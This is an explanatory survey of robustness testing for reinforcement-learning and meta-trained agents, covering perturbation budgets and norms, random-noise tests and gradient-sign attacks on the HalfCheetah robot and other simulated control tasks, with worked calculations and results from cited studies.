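# Testing meta-trained reinforcement-learning agents with random noise, gradient attacks and learned attackers

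## Background: agents that adapt, and what it means to perturb them

Reinforcement learning trains a program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Most agents now use neural networks to turn sensor readings into actions, and small errors in the readings can greatly change the actions. Robustness testing measures this sensitivity. A tester corrupts part of the exchange between the agent and its environment, runs the agent, and records how much reward it loses.

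Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little experience. Such an agent is still learning when the test begins. This complicates the test, because errors in the agent's observations can affect what it learns as well as what it does.

### A two-legged runner

HalfCheetah is a standard test environment in which an agent controls a two-dimensional robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Half Cheetah*, the robot has nine body parts and eight joints, and the agent drives six of the joints: the front and back thighs, shins and feet. An *action* is a list of six torques, each between −1 and 1. One step lasts 0.05 seconds, and an episode normally runs for 1,000 steps, or fifty simulated seconds.

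The *state* is everything the simulator needs to compute what happens next, which here means nine positions and nine velocities. The *observation* is what the agent receives. By default it has 17 numbers, because the environment leaves out the robot's horizontal position. These numbers are a height in metres, joint and body angles in radians, and all nine velocities.

The reward at each step is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort (0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, so at most 0.6). The simulator computes the speed from the horizontal position, which is the only number the agent doesn't observe. An attacker who falsifies the agent's speed reading therefore lowers the reward only if the false reading makes the agent run worse.

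A *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ for an observation $o$; here it is a neural network with weights $\theta$. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Test results are usually the undiscounted sum. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary HalfCheetah agent that averaged 7,117 over 50 episodes, or about seven units of reward a step. That figure is a *clean return*, measured without perturbation. The same agent's total under perturbation is its *attacked return*, and the *degradation* is the clean return minus the attacked return.

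*Value functions* predict returns. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual two. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The distinction between reward and value matters to an attacker. A HalfCheetah episode does not end when the robot flips over, so one bad torque may barely reduce the reward on that step but lose most of the reward for the rest of the run. Unlike the immediate reward, the $Q$ value of that action includes the later loss.

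### Adapting to a new task

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes meta-reinforcement learning as two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the agent to one task, and the outer loop, which runs only during meta-training, improves the inner loop across many tasks. The tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in reward, dynamics or where an episode starts.

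The best-known gradient-based method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. One of their test problems used a planar cheetah. Each task set a goal speed, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and the reward was the negative gap between the robot's speed and the goal. The agent was not told the goal, so it had to work from the rewards. On a new task, MAML goes through these steps:

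1. Start from the shared parameters $\theta$ and run $K$ trajectories (complete records of an episode's observations, actions and rewards). For the cheetah, Finn and colleagues used 20 trajectories of 200 steps, which makes 4,000 steps of experience.
2. Estimate the gradient of the expected return $J$ with respect to $\theta$.
3. Take one step along that gradient: $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
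4. Run new trajectories with $\theta'$ and record the returns.

(The original paper writes step 3 with a minus sign, because it minimises a loss equal to the negative return. The update is the same.)

The gradient in step 2 comes from the policy-gradient method REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat J(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^k \mid o_t^k)\,\hat A_t^k$$

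Here $\hat A_t^k$ is the reward that followed the action, minus a baseline for the usual reward at that point. The update makes actions more probable if they preceded better-than-usual reward. It also depends on the observations $o_t^k$, so a corrupted observation can affect the adapted weights.

During meta-training, the outer loop runs all four steps on a batch of tasks and then changes $\theta$ to increase the returns in step 4. Because $\theta'$ depends on $\theta$, this requires differentiating through the adaptation step. The resulting $\theta$ only has to be a good starting point for adaptation, and need not make the agent a good runner at any particular speed. Finn and colleagues remark that their training can be seen as maximising how sensitive the losses on new tasks are to the parameters, so that a small change brings a large improvement. Parameters this easy to improve may also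 be easy to make worse, but that is a conjecture the definition doesn't settle.

After meta-training, $\theta$ is the fixed starting point for every new task. *Meta-test time* is the stage at which the agent is given new tasks. Steps 1 to 3 are its *adaptation phase* and step 4 is its *scoring phase*. In the simplest setting that Beck and colleagues describe for MAML, the agent adapts using one episode and is scored on another. Only the second episode counts towards the objective, so poor returns in the adaptation phase don't directly lower it.

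Other meta-trained agents adapt without a gradient step. Beck and colleagues describe RL² as a recurrent agent that feeds states, actions and rewards into a network whose hidden state carries over from one episode to the next while the weights stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines in-context agents as agents that also keep their parameters fixed and infer the task from a record of past interaction included in their input.

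### What a perturbation can change

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop. An observation perturbation changes a reading before it reaches the policy, so the agent might receive 0.5 radians when the runner's thigh is at 0.4. An action perturbation changes the torque after the policy has chosen it, as a worn motor would. A reward perturbation changes the reward the agent receives. A dynamics perturbation changes the robot or its surroundings, for example by lengthening the torso or adding a headwind.

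Perturbing an agent's observations and perturbing its dynamics are different tests, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. An observation perturbation leaves the physics unchanged, so the right action is still available, but the agent has worse information for choosing it. Under a dynamics perturbation, the agent may observe its state perfectly and still fail, because the torques that used to work no longer do. "Robust reinforcement learning" can refer to either, and Zhang and colleagues warn against confusing their setting, which perturbs observations, with the *robust Markov decision process*, in which the worst case is taken over the environment's transition probabilities.

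An ordinary policy with frozen weights does not use rewards after training, so tampering with them at test time does not affect its behavior. For this reason, the literature mostly treats reward tampering as a training-time attack. A meta-trained agent, however, still uses rewards at meta-test time. MAML uses them to compute its gradient, and RL² takes the previous reward as an input at every step. Beck and colleagues' formal treatment includes the previous reward in the observation, so a test that perturbs "the observations" of such an agent needs to specify whether the reward is among them.

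Observation perturbations, in the narrower sense that leaves the reward alone, are the main subject here.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard formal model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The *state-adversarial* version adds a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, which contains every false reading the adversary may substitute for $s$. One step then goes as follows:

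- The environment is in the true state $s$.
- The adversary picks a reading $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
- The agent draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$.
- The environment moves to its next state according to $p(\cdot \mid s, a)$, from the true $s$.

They give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. An error in the coordinates doesn't move the car, but the car can hit a wall if it follows a route planned from the wrong coordinates.

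The model differs from a partially observable process, in which the agent also lacks the true state, because there the readings follow fixed probabilities. Here the adversary may choose the most harmful reading every time. The lowest expected return that any permitted $\nu$ can cause is the *worst-case return*:

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) = \min_{\nu}\,\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

Any particular attack gives only an upper bound on the worst-case expected return. If an attack lowers the expected return to 2,000, the worst case is 2,000 or lower.

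A policy with the best clean return can have a worst-case return of zero, even in a tiny problem. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with three states and two actions. An adversary that swaps the readings of the first two states and reports the third as the first makes the best ordinary policy choose the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward because its actions don't depend on the readings, so the adversary can't affect it. They also prove that some state-adversarial processes have no policy that is best in every state at once, whereas a finite Markov decision process without an adversary always has one.

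Their analysis assumes that the adversary and the policy it attacks are both fixed over time, and that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state. A MAML agent satisfies the fixed-policy assumption during the scoring phase, when $\theta'$ no longer changes, but not over the whole of meta-test time, because it collects trajectories with one policy and is scored on another.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

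In their experiments Zhang and colleagues define the permitted readings by distance:

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \lVert \hat s - s \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. The $L_\infty$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is its largest entry in absolute value, so an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can shift every reading by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so a large shift in one reading leaves less of the budget for the others.

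The choice of norm strongly affects how large a perturbation a given $\varepsilon$ allows. The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.15$ on HalfCheetah. If all 17 readings move by the full 0.15, the perturbation has an $L_2$ length of about 0.62. An $L_2$ budget of 0.15, spread evenly, would allow only 0.036 per reading. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings and the same $L_\infty$ budget in that study, the maximum $L_2$ length is about 1.58. Reporting $\varepsilon = 0.15$ without the norm therefore leaves the maximum length uncertain by a factor of about four on HalfCheetah and more than ten on Ant.

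Two papers could also report the same $\varepsilon$ on the same robot but test quite different perturbations, because the effect of a budget depends on the units. In raw units, 0.15 is nearly nine degrees on a joint angle and 15 centimetres per second on forward speed. Zhang and colleagues avoid mixing radians with metres by applying the norm to normalized states, which put all readings on a common scale. Suppose that normalizing divides each reading by its standard deviation, and that a thigh angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians and a shin's angular velocity one of 10 radians per second (both figures invented for the example). The same normalized budget of 0.15 then permits errors of 0.075 radians and 1.5 radians per second. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead applies the bound to raw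 coordinates, before any normalization inside the victim (the agent under test), which makes its budgets specific to each environment.

The budget also applies to each step separately. Over a full HalfCheetah episode, the attacker can make a thousand perturbations, each within $\varepsilon$, unless the test limits how often the attacker may act.

### Threat models

A *threat model* states what the attacker may perturb, by how much, when, and with what knowledge of the victim. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides its threat model into objective, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker aims to minimise the victim's total reward by altering the inputs to the victim's policy.

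Studies vary most in what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients through them, as in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026). A *black-box* attacker lacks the weights, but black-box attackers differ widely in what else they have. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack*, the attacker may interact with the unattacked environment, and it builds a substitute policy to imitate the victim. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, the attacker has only recordings of someone, not necessarily the victim, performing the task safely. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates attackers who can read an observation before altering it, such as an eavesdropper on a network link, from those who can only alter it without reading it, as in GPS spoofing.

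When the victim is meta-trained, the timing of an attack and the attacker's knowledge depend on each other. The attacker may act in the adaptation phase, the scoring phase or both. White-box access to the shared parameters $\theta$ does not include access to the adapted parameters $\theta'$. An attacker who copied the network before deployment would also need the adaptation trajectories and the update rule to reconstruct the policy used in the scoring phase.

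### Three ways to choose a perturbation

Random noise is the simplest perturbation. The tester draws each error from a probability distribution, usually uniform or Gaussian, without using any information about the victim. Uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ always stays within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the tester has to clip it to stay within the budget. Random noise resembles ordinary sensor imprecision.

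Gradient-based attacks use the same method as training, which computes how a loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how a chosen loss changes with each input, and shifts the inputs to increase that loss. The loss might measure how far the agent's action departs from the one it would otherwise have taken, or how low a value function rates the action. The attacker needs gradients from the victim or from a similar model, and typically computes a new perturbation for each observation.

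A learned attacker is a second model trained to produce the perturbations. In Zhang and colleagues' version, it is a neural network that takes in the true state and outputs a shift in the readings, which the procedure then trims to fit the budget. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. It treats the victim as part of its environment, so it needs no gradients from the victim, but it must run against the victim many times before the test. It is trained to maximise its return over a whole episode, so it can favour an error that barely lowers the runner's reward at first but makes it fall twenty steps later.

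## Random noise: what it tests and what it misses

Random noise is the robustness test that takes the least compute, because it needs neither gradients nor a second trained network. The result depends on how the tester samples the errors, how large they are on each sensor, and how long each one lasts.

### Distribution, scale and clipping

Suppose a tester has an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 0.15$ for HalfCheetah's 17 readings. Uniform noise draws each error evenly from the range −0.15 to 0.15. Random-sign noise shifts each reading by exactly 0.15, up or down with equal probability. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, about 32% of the errors exceed the budget. Clipping those errors to ±0.15 also weakens the noise. The resulting sizes are as follows.

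| Noise with a nominal size of 0.15 | Typical error per reading (root mean square) | Typical $L_2$ length over 17 readings | Steps on which every reading stays within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.087 | 0.36 | all |
| Gaussian, clipped | 0.108 | 0.44 | all |
| Random sign | 0.15 | 0.62 | all |
| Gaussian, unclipped | 0.15 | 0.62 | about 0.15% |

Random-sign noise is thus about 1.7 times as large as uniform noise under the same budget. It is also the natural control for a gradient-sign attack, because both shift every reading by the same $\varepsilon$. The attack does more damage because it picks every sign to increase a chosen loss, whereas the effects of random signs partly cancel.

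Clipping noisy actions can reduce an agent's average power. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the action and then clips the result to the permitted range of −1 to 1. If the policy already outputs the maximum torque of 1, clipping removes only the upward errors, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 lowers the average torque to about 0.94. An agent that often drives its motors at full power therefore faces a small, steady loss of power in addition to the noise.

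Sensors can use different units, so the tester should scale the noise to each sensor's normal range. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that the effect of noise also depends on which sensor receives it. The paper describes agents trained on three small control tasks with independent Gaussian noise added to selected readings. A variance of 0.02 often left returns near the noise-free level. Variances of 1 and 2 lowered them substantially, particularly when the noise affected critical angles or velocities.

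The term for the noise scale also needs checking, because Gu and colleagues call the second parameter of their Gaussian the variance when they define it but the standard deviation when they report their experiments. A variance of 0.1 means a standard deviation of about 0.32, so confusing the two would change the noise scale more than threefold.

### How long an error lasts

Most random-noise tests draw a fresh error at every step, but real sensors also have errors that persist. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle gives position readings that are off in the same way for a whole episode, and a sensor's zero point can drift as it warms up.

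Errors drawn independently at each step tend to cancel out over an episode. If they have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.003. A constant offset of 0.1, by contrast, averages 0.1 however long the episode lasts.

A simple controller shows how this carries over into motion. Let $x_t$ be a joint's distance from where the agent wants it. The agent reads $x_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ is the sensor error, and at each step corrects a fraction $k$ of what it reads:

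$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,(x_t + e_t)$$

If the error is a constant $b$, the joint settles at $x = -b$, where the reading is zero and the corrections stop. If the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the joint fluctuates around the correct position with variance $k\sigma^2/(2-k)$. For $k = 0.1$, its standard deviation is $0.23\sigma$. So a constant error of 0.1 radians misplaces the joint by 0.1 radians, while independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians make it fluctuate by about 0.023 radians.

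Slow drift lies between the two. It is commonly modelled as first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), noise, where each error is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus a new random term. If the overall size of the noise is held at $\sigma$, the joint wanders by $0.71\sigma$ when $\varphi = 0.9$ and by $0.96\sigma$ when $\varphi = 0.99$. On HalfCheetah, with steps of 0.05 seconds, an error with $\varphi = 0.99$ lasts roughly five seconds, and the controller follows it almost as fully as it follows a constant offset.

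The calculation assumes a linear response, but a running robot responds roughly linearly only while the errors are small. HalfCheetah's effort penalty depends on squared torque, so jitter increases the penalty even if it averages to zero. Jitter with a standard deviation of 0.3 on all six torques would add about 54 to the penalty over a full episode (ignoring clipping), which is small compared with a clean return of 7,117. Falls are a bigger concern, because if one large error tips the robot over, later errors in the opposite direction don't put it back on its feet.

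Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, tested both kinds of error on a cart-pole, a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. White noise, their name for fresh errors, did little harm when added to observations or actions. A step disturbance, which starts two time steps into the episode and then stays constant, did much more harm, and even a small one lowered performance sharply. The scales aren't strictly the same, since the noise is measured by its standard deviation and the step by its fixed magnitude, but the difference is in the direction expected from the calculation.

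*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot hand. It compares zero-mean Gaussian noise in the estimated state with the same noise plus an offset that stays constant for the episode. Performance on both tasks stayed above 60% under fairly strong noise, such as a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. On the syringe-assembly task, however, larger offsets pushed the policy below a baseline that sensed only the hand's own joints, so the biased estimates were worse than no estimates. Part of the gap may arise because the policies were trained with noise similar to the Gaussian noise in the test. The offset also increases the total error.

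An agent may tolerate an offset in one direction and fail when it is in the other. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tests for this by applying a persistent offset of 10 millimetres in either direction to 24 policies that had learned from demonstrations with noisy readings. The test also has to let the errors reach the policy while it is acting. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds AR(1) noise to trajectories that have already been recorded. This suits its purpose of checking whether a score can detect the noise, but it can't show a loss of return, because the policy never acted on the false readings.

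Some random-noise tests include a constant offset without calling it one. In an experiment on the four-legged Ant, Gu and colleagues draw uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8. This noise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.17, so a constant shift accounts for nearly 90% of its mean square. They use it as the random baseline for an attacker built on a large language model, which reads the current state and reward and proposes a false state with noise limited to the same range. The attacker hurt the agent's performance more than the uniform noise did, but because the baseline is mostly a constant bias, this result is little evidence of how the attacker compares with zero-mean noise.

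### Where the disturbance enters

Glossop and colleagues' main finding was that their agents withstood disturbances to actions better than disturbances to observations or to the dynamics. An action disturbance was an extra force on the cart, measured in newtons. An observation disturbance altered all four readings (position, angle and the two velocities). A dynamics disturbance was a tapping force on the top of the pole.

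The tests covered four training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are standard algorithms that include nothing specifically for robustness. RARL trains the agent against one adversary, and RAP against a population of them. All four agents trained from varied starting states, without the disturbances used in testing. In testing, each agent ran 25 episodes of at most 250 steps from a single fixed starting state.

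| Disturbance | On dynamics | On actions | On observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | low robustness, roughly linear decline | little harm | little harm |
| Step (constant from the second step) | large loss | PPO nearly unaffected up to 5 newtons, then a steep drop | steep drop once the agent loses the pole |
| Impulse (two steps long) | sharp drop | sharp drop | little effect, even when very large |
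| Sawtooth wave | low robustness | PPO holds up best, SAC poorly | rapid fall to zero |
| Triangle wave | similar to sawtooth | similar to sawtooth | falls to zero even earlier |

The ranking does not hold in the impulse test, where observation disturbances did the least harm. This is because the agent makes two wrong corrections after two false readings and then sees the true state again, while two steps of a strong force can push the pole beyond recovery. Any ranking of injection points also depends partly on the ranges that the tester chose, since no common scale equates five newtons with a tenth of a radian. The score averages only over the steps that each episode ran, so an agent that drops the pole early is not penalized for the steps it missed.

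Gaussian noise produces a similar ordering on HalfCheetah. Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC with zero-mean noise on either the observed state or the action, at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15, using three training seeds. They plotted the returns but did not tabulate them. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-analyzes the PPO results and reports high losses from observation noise at both levels. Action noise caused smaller losses, but they grew more between 0.1 and 0.15. An agent that seems to tolerate action noise at 0.1 may therefore be close to a level it cannot tolerate.

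The taxonomy also classes action noise as a change in the dynamics. With this noise, the same torque chosen by the policy leads to a wider spread of next states. Tolerating noisy motors is therefore more like tolerating altered physics than tolerating bad sensors.

### Noise during training and noise added afterwards

Gu and colleagues ran their HalfCheetah tests in two settings. In the *in-training* setting, noise is present during both training and testing. In the *post-training* setting, it is present only during testing. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most in the post-training setting.

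Adding noise only after training measures how much return a finished policy loses. If noise is also present during training, the score combines two effects, because the noise makes learning harder but the agent can also learn actions that work despite it. Separating these effects requires training one agent with noise and another without it, then testing each agent both with and without noise.

Robust Gymnasium labels its reward-noise experiment a post-training attack, but Gu and colleagues trained the PPO agents with noisy rewards and evaluated them without noise. Those agents scored higher than an agent trained on true rewards. As noted in the taxonomy, this compares differently trained policies and does not measure how a fixed policy degrades. The advantage was also smaller at the higher noise level and, with three seeds, may be partly due to chance.

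The benefit of training with noise is less certain than the in-training results suggest. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP for a million steps at various levels of white noise and tested every agent at every level. Agents trained with little or no noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. When observations were noisy during training, returns dropped suddenly to nearly zero. They suspected that agents trained with noise needed more time, so they extended PPO's training with noisy dynamics to 1.5 and 2 million steps, but performance got worse. They suggest that the agent fails to learn the cart-pole and the noise at once.

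Varying the physics during training worked much better. The paper's supplement reports results for PPO agents trained on cart-poles with randomised lengths and masses. Under combined observation and action noise, the root-mean-square tracking error was 2.53 for the ordinary PPO agent and 0.35 for the agent trained with the widest randomisation. The ordinary agent's error had a standard deviation of 5.96, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of its average. Without disturbances, the widely randomised agent did somewhat worse, with an error of 0.28 against 0.18. On a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle, randomised training failed to match PPO's low error even without disturbances.

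The disagreement with Gu and colleagues probably comes from the amount of noise. An agent can learn to be cautious when the noise is small relative to what it needs to perceive, but it has little to learn from when the noise is large enough to hide the state.

### Failures too rare to turn up

Average returns can hide an occasional disaster, and random testing is inefficient at finding one. If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each independent episode, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

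$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. It could be 6% after 50 such episodes and 11% after 25.

The episodes have to be independent in whatever might cause the failure. If each episode has one constant offset, 300 episodes test only 300 offsets, even if the agent takes 300,000 steps. If a meta-trained agent adapts once and is then scored on 300 episodes, all of them use the same adapted policy. The scores therefore provide almost no information about how often adaptation itself goes wrong. The tester has to count separate adaptation runs to measure that.

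The bound also applies only to the kind of noise the tester drew. Random signs on 17 readings give 131,072 possible patterns at each step. If a running robot fell only when one particular pattern occurred three steps in a row, random-sign noise would make it fall in fewer than one in a trillion episodes. A tester would correctly conclude that such noise is practically harmless, but an attacker who knew the pattern could topple the robot every time.

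Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much random testing it takes to find rare failures. They varied the starting conditions but not the sensor readings. In one task, an agent drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it had to keep a humanoid body standing from a randomly chosen initial pose and failed if the body fell.

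The guided search uses a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The final agent fails too rarely to train such a predictor, so the network is trained on records from earlier in the agent's training, when failures were common. The search then draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

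For the median of five driving agents, random testing needed 1,000 episodes to find a failure and guided search needed 5. For the humanoid, random testing needed 110,000 episodes and guided search needed 33. A random tester would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent used for its training. Including the time to train its predictor, guided search was 27 times as fast as random testing on driving and 61 times as fast on the humanoid.

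Rare failures also make it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so there was no basis for ranking those 36. The guided method could rank them because it also estimates how often failures occur. It tests risky starts more often than they would naturally arise, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If it makes a start ten times as common, a failure there counts for one tenth. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three at 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing.

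The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. If the final agent has a weakness that its predecessors lacked, the predictor may steer the search away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel in case this happens, which at most doubles the testing needed.

The same idea would suit a test with constant sensor offsets, because an offset that lasts a whole episode can be treated as a starting condition. HalfCheetah has only 17 offsets to search over. Fresh noise at every step of a full episode consists of 17,000 separate numbers, a far larger space to sample for noise that makes the robot fall.

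## Gradient-sign attacks and their iterated forms

A gradient attack replaces the search over 17,000 numbers with a separate calculation at each step. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. It adds to the observation $o$ the perturbation

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o)\big)$$

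where $J$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The sign is +1 or −1 for each reading, or 0 if its gradient is exactly zero, so nearly every reading moves by the full budget. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is cheap enough to repeat at every step of an episode.

### How much the signs matter

Suppose that one output of the policy, such as the torque on the back thigh, is a weighted sum of the readings, $w \cdot o$. A perturbation changes it by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, no term can exceed $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and every term reaches that limit when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. The gradient of $w \cdot o$ is $w$, so this is exactly the FGSM perturbation, and nothing else within the $L_\infty$ budget does better. Its effect is

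$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Random signs of the same size have an average effect of zero and a typical (root-mean-square) effect of

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$$

If all $d$ weights have the same magnitude $m$, the two effects are $\varepsilon m d$ and $\varepsilon m \sqrt{d}$, so FGSM is $\sqrt{d}$ times as strong. Unequal weights reduce this advantage. It disappears if a single reading carries almost all the weight, since both methods shift that reading by $\varepsilon$. For weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, FGSM is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$ times as strong.

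| Input | Number of values $d$ | FGSM's advantage, equal weights | FGSM's advantage, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Ant | 111 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| One 84 × 84 frame | 7,056 | 84 | 67 |
| Stack of four such frames | 28,224 | 168 | 134 |

Many agents that play Atari games receive the four latest frames as one stack. An attack on the whole stack can change the three older frames as well as the newest, so the attacker needs access to both the agent's memory and its incoming frames.

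FGSM's calculation is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate to 99%, where pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

Unlike a linear policy's weights, a neural network's effective weights change as hidden units switch on and off, so the gradient at the clean observation may point the wrong way once the readings have moved by $\varepsilon$. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that FGSM still often works because deep networks often learn piecewise linear functions with surprisingly large pieces. HalfCheetah's policy also has six outputs, each with its own weights, so one set of signs can't push all six torques to their worst values at once. A motor already at its limit of 1 can't be pushed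 any higher.

### Choosing a loss

An attack on a classifier usually raises the loss for the correct label. An agent's observations have no labels, so the attacker needs a different loss.

Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preferred action as the label, on the assumption that a well-trained agent usually prefers the right action. If $a^*$ is the most probable action for the clean observation, the loss is

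$$J(o+\delta) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid o+\delta)$$

Raising the loss makes $a^*$ less probable, whatever action replaces it. This works for agents that assign a probability to each of a few actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a $Q$ value for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change in the observation usually doesn't affect that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the $Q$ values into probabilities with a softmax function, for the attack only.

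The softmax can fail too. If the best $Q$ value exceeds the others by a little over 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so FGSM leaves the observation unchanged and the test records a clean return as an attacked one. Logging the size of each perturbation would reveal this.

For continuous actions such as torques, the usual loss is the divergence between the clean and perturbed policies. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, call this the maximal action difference attack. If the policy draws its torques from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(o)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the divergence is

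$$J(\hat o) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu(\hat o)-\mu(o)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat o)-\mu(o)\big)$$

This loss has its minimum of zero at $\hat o = o$, where its gradient is also zero, so FGSM started from the clean observation leaves it unchanged. With a single torque $w \cdot o$, the loss is proportional to $(w \cdot \delta)^2$, so raising the torque increases the loss as much as lowering it by the same amount. Starting from a small random displacement favors one direction and makes the gradient nonzero. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to their gradient steps.

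They justify the loss with a theorem that no permitted attack can lower a policy's value by more than a constant times the largest *total variation distance* between its clean and perturbed action distributions (the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of actions). With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for one step. No attack can lower a value by more than 200 times that reward anyway, so the bound is informative only if the distance stays below about 1%. A policy is therefore safe if its action distribution barely changes, but a large change may or may not lower its value much.

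A third option is to use a *critic*, a network that estimates values. The attacker looks for a false reading $\hat o$ that minimises $Q(o, \pi(\hat o))$, the value of taking the misled action in the true state. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier version of this attack used $Q(\hat o, \pi(\hat o))$ instead, and that the corrected form was more successful. Agents trained with PPO have no $Q$ network, only an estimate of state values $V$. Minimising $V(\hat o)$ finds a reading that would describe a bad situation if it were true, but that reading may not cause a bad action. For example, a runner whose false reading indicates that it is about to fall may still apply good torques.

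Zhang and colleagues compared these losses on PPO agents for three simulated walking robots, over 50 episodes each, using $V$ as the critic.

| Robot and $L_\infty$ budget | Clean return | Random noise | Critic attack | Maximal action difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 |

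On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa, a gradient attack whose critic must first be trained on the victim's behaviour, cut the agent's return to 914. The critic attack did less harm to the same agent than random noise, and the action-difference attack did about as much harm as noise. A tester who used only noise and these two attacks would have called the agent robust.

### The first attacks on agents

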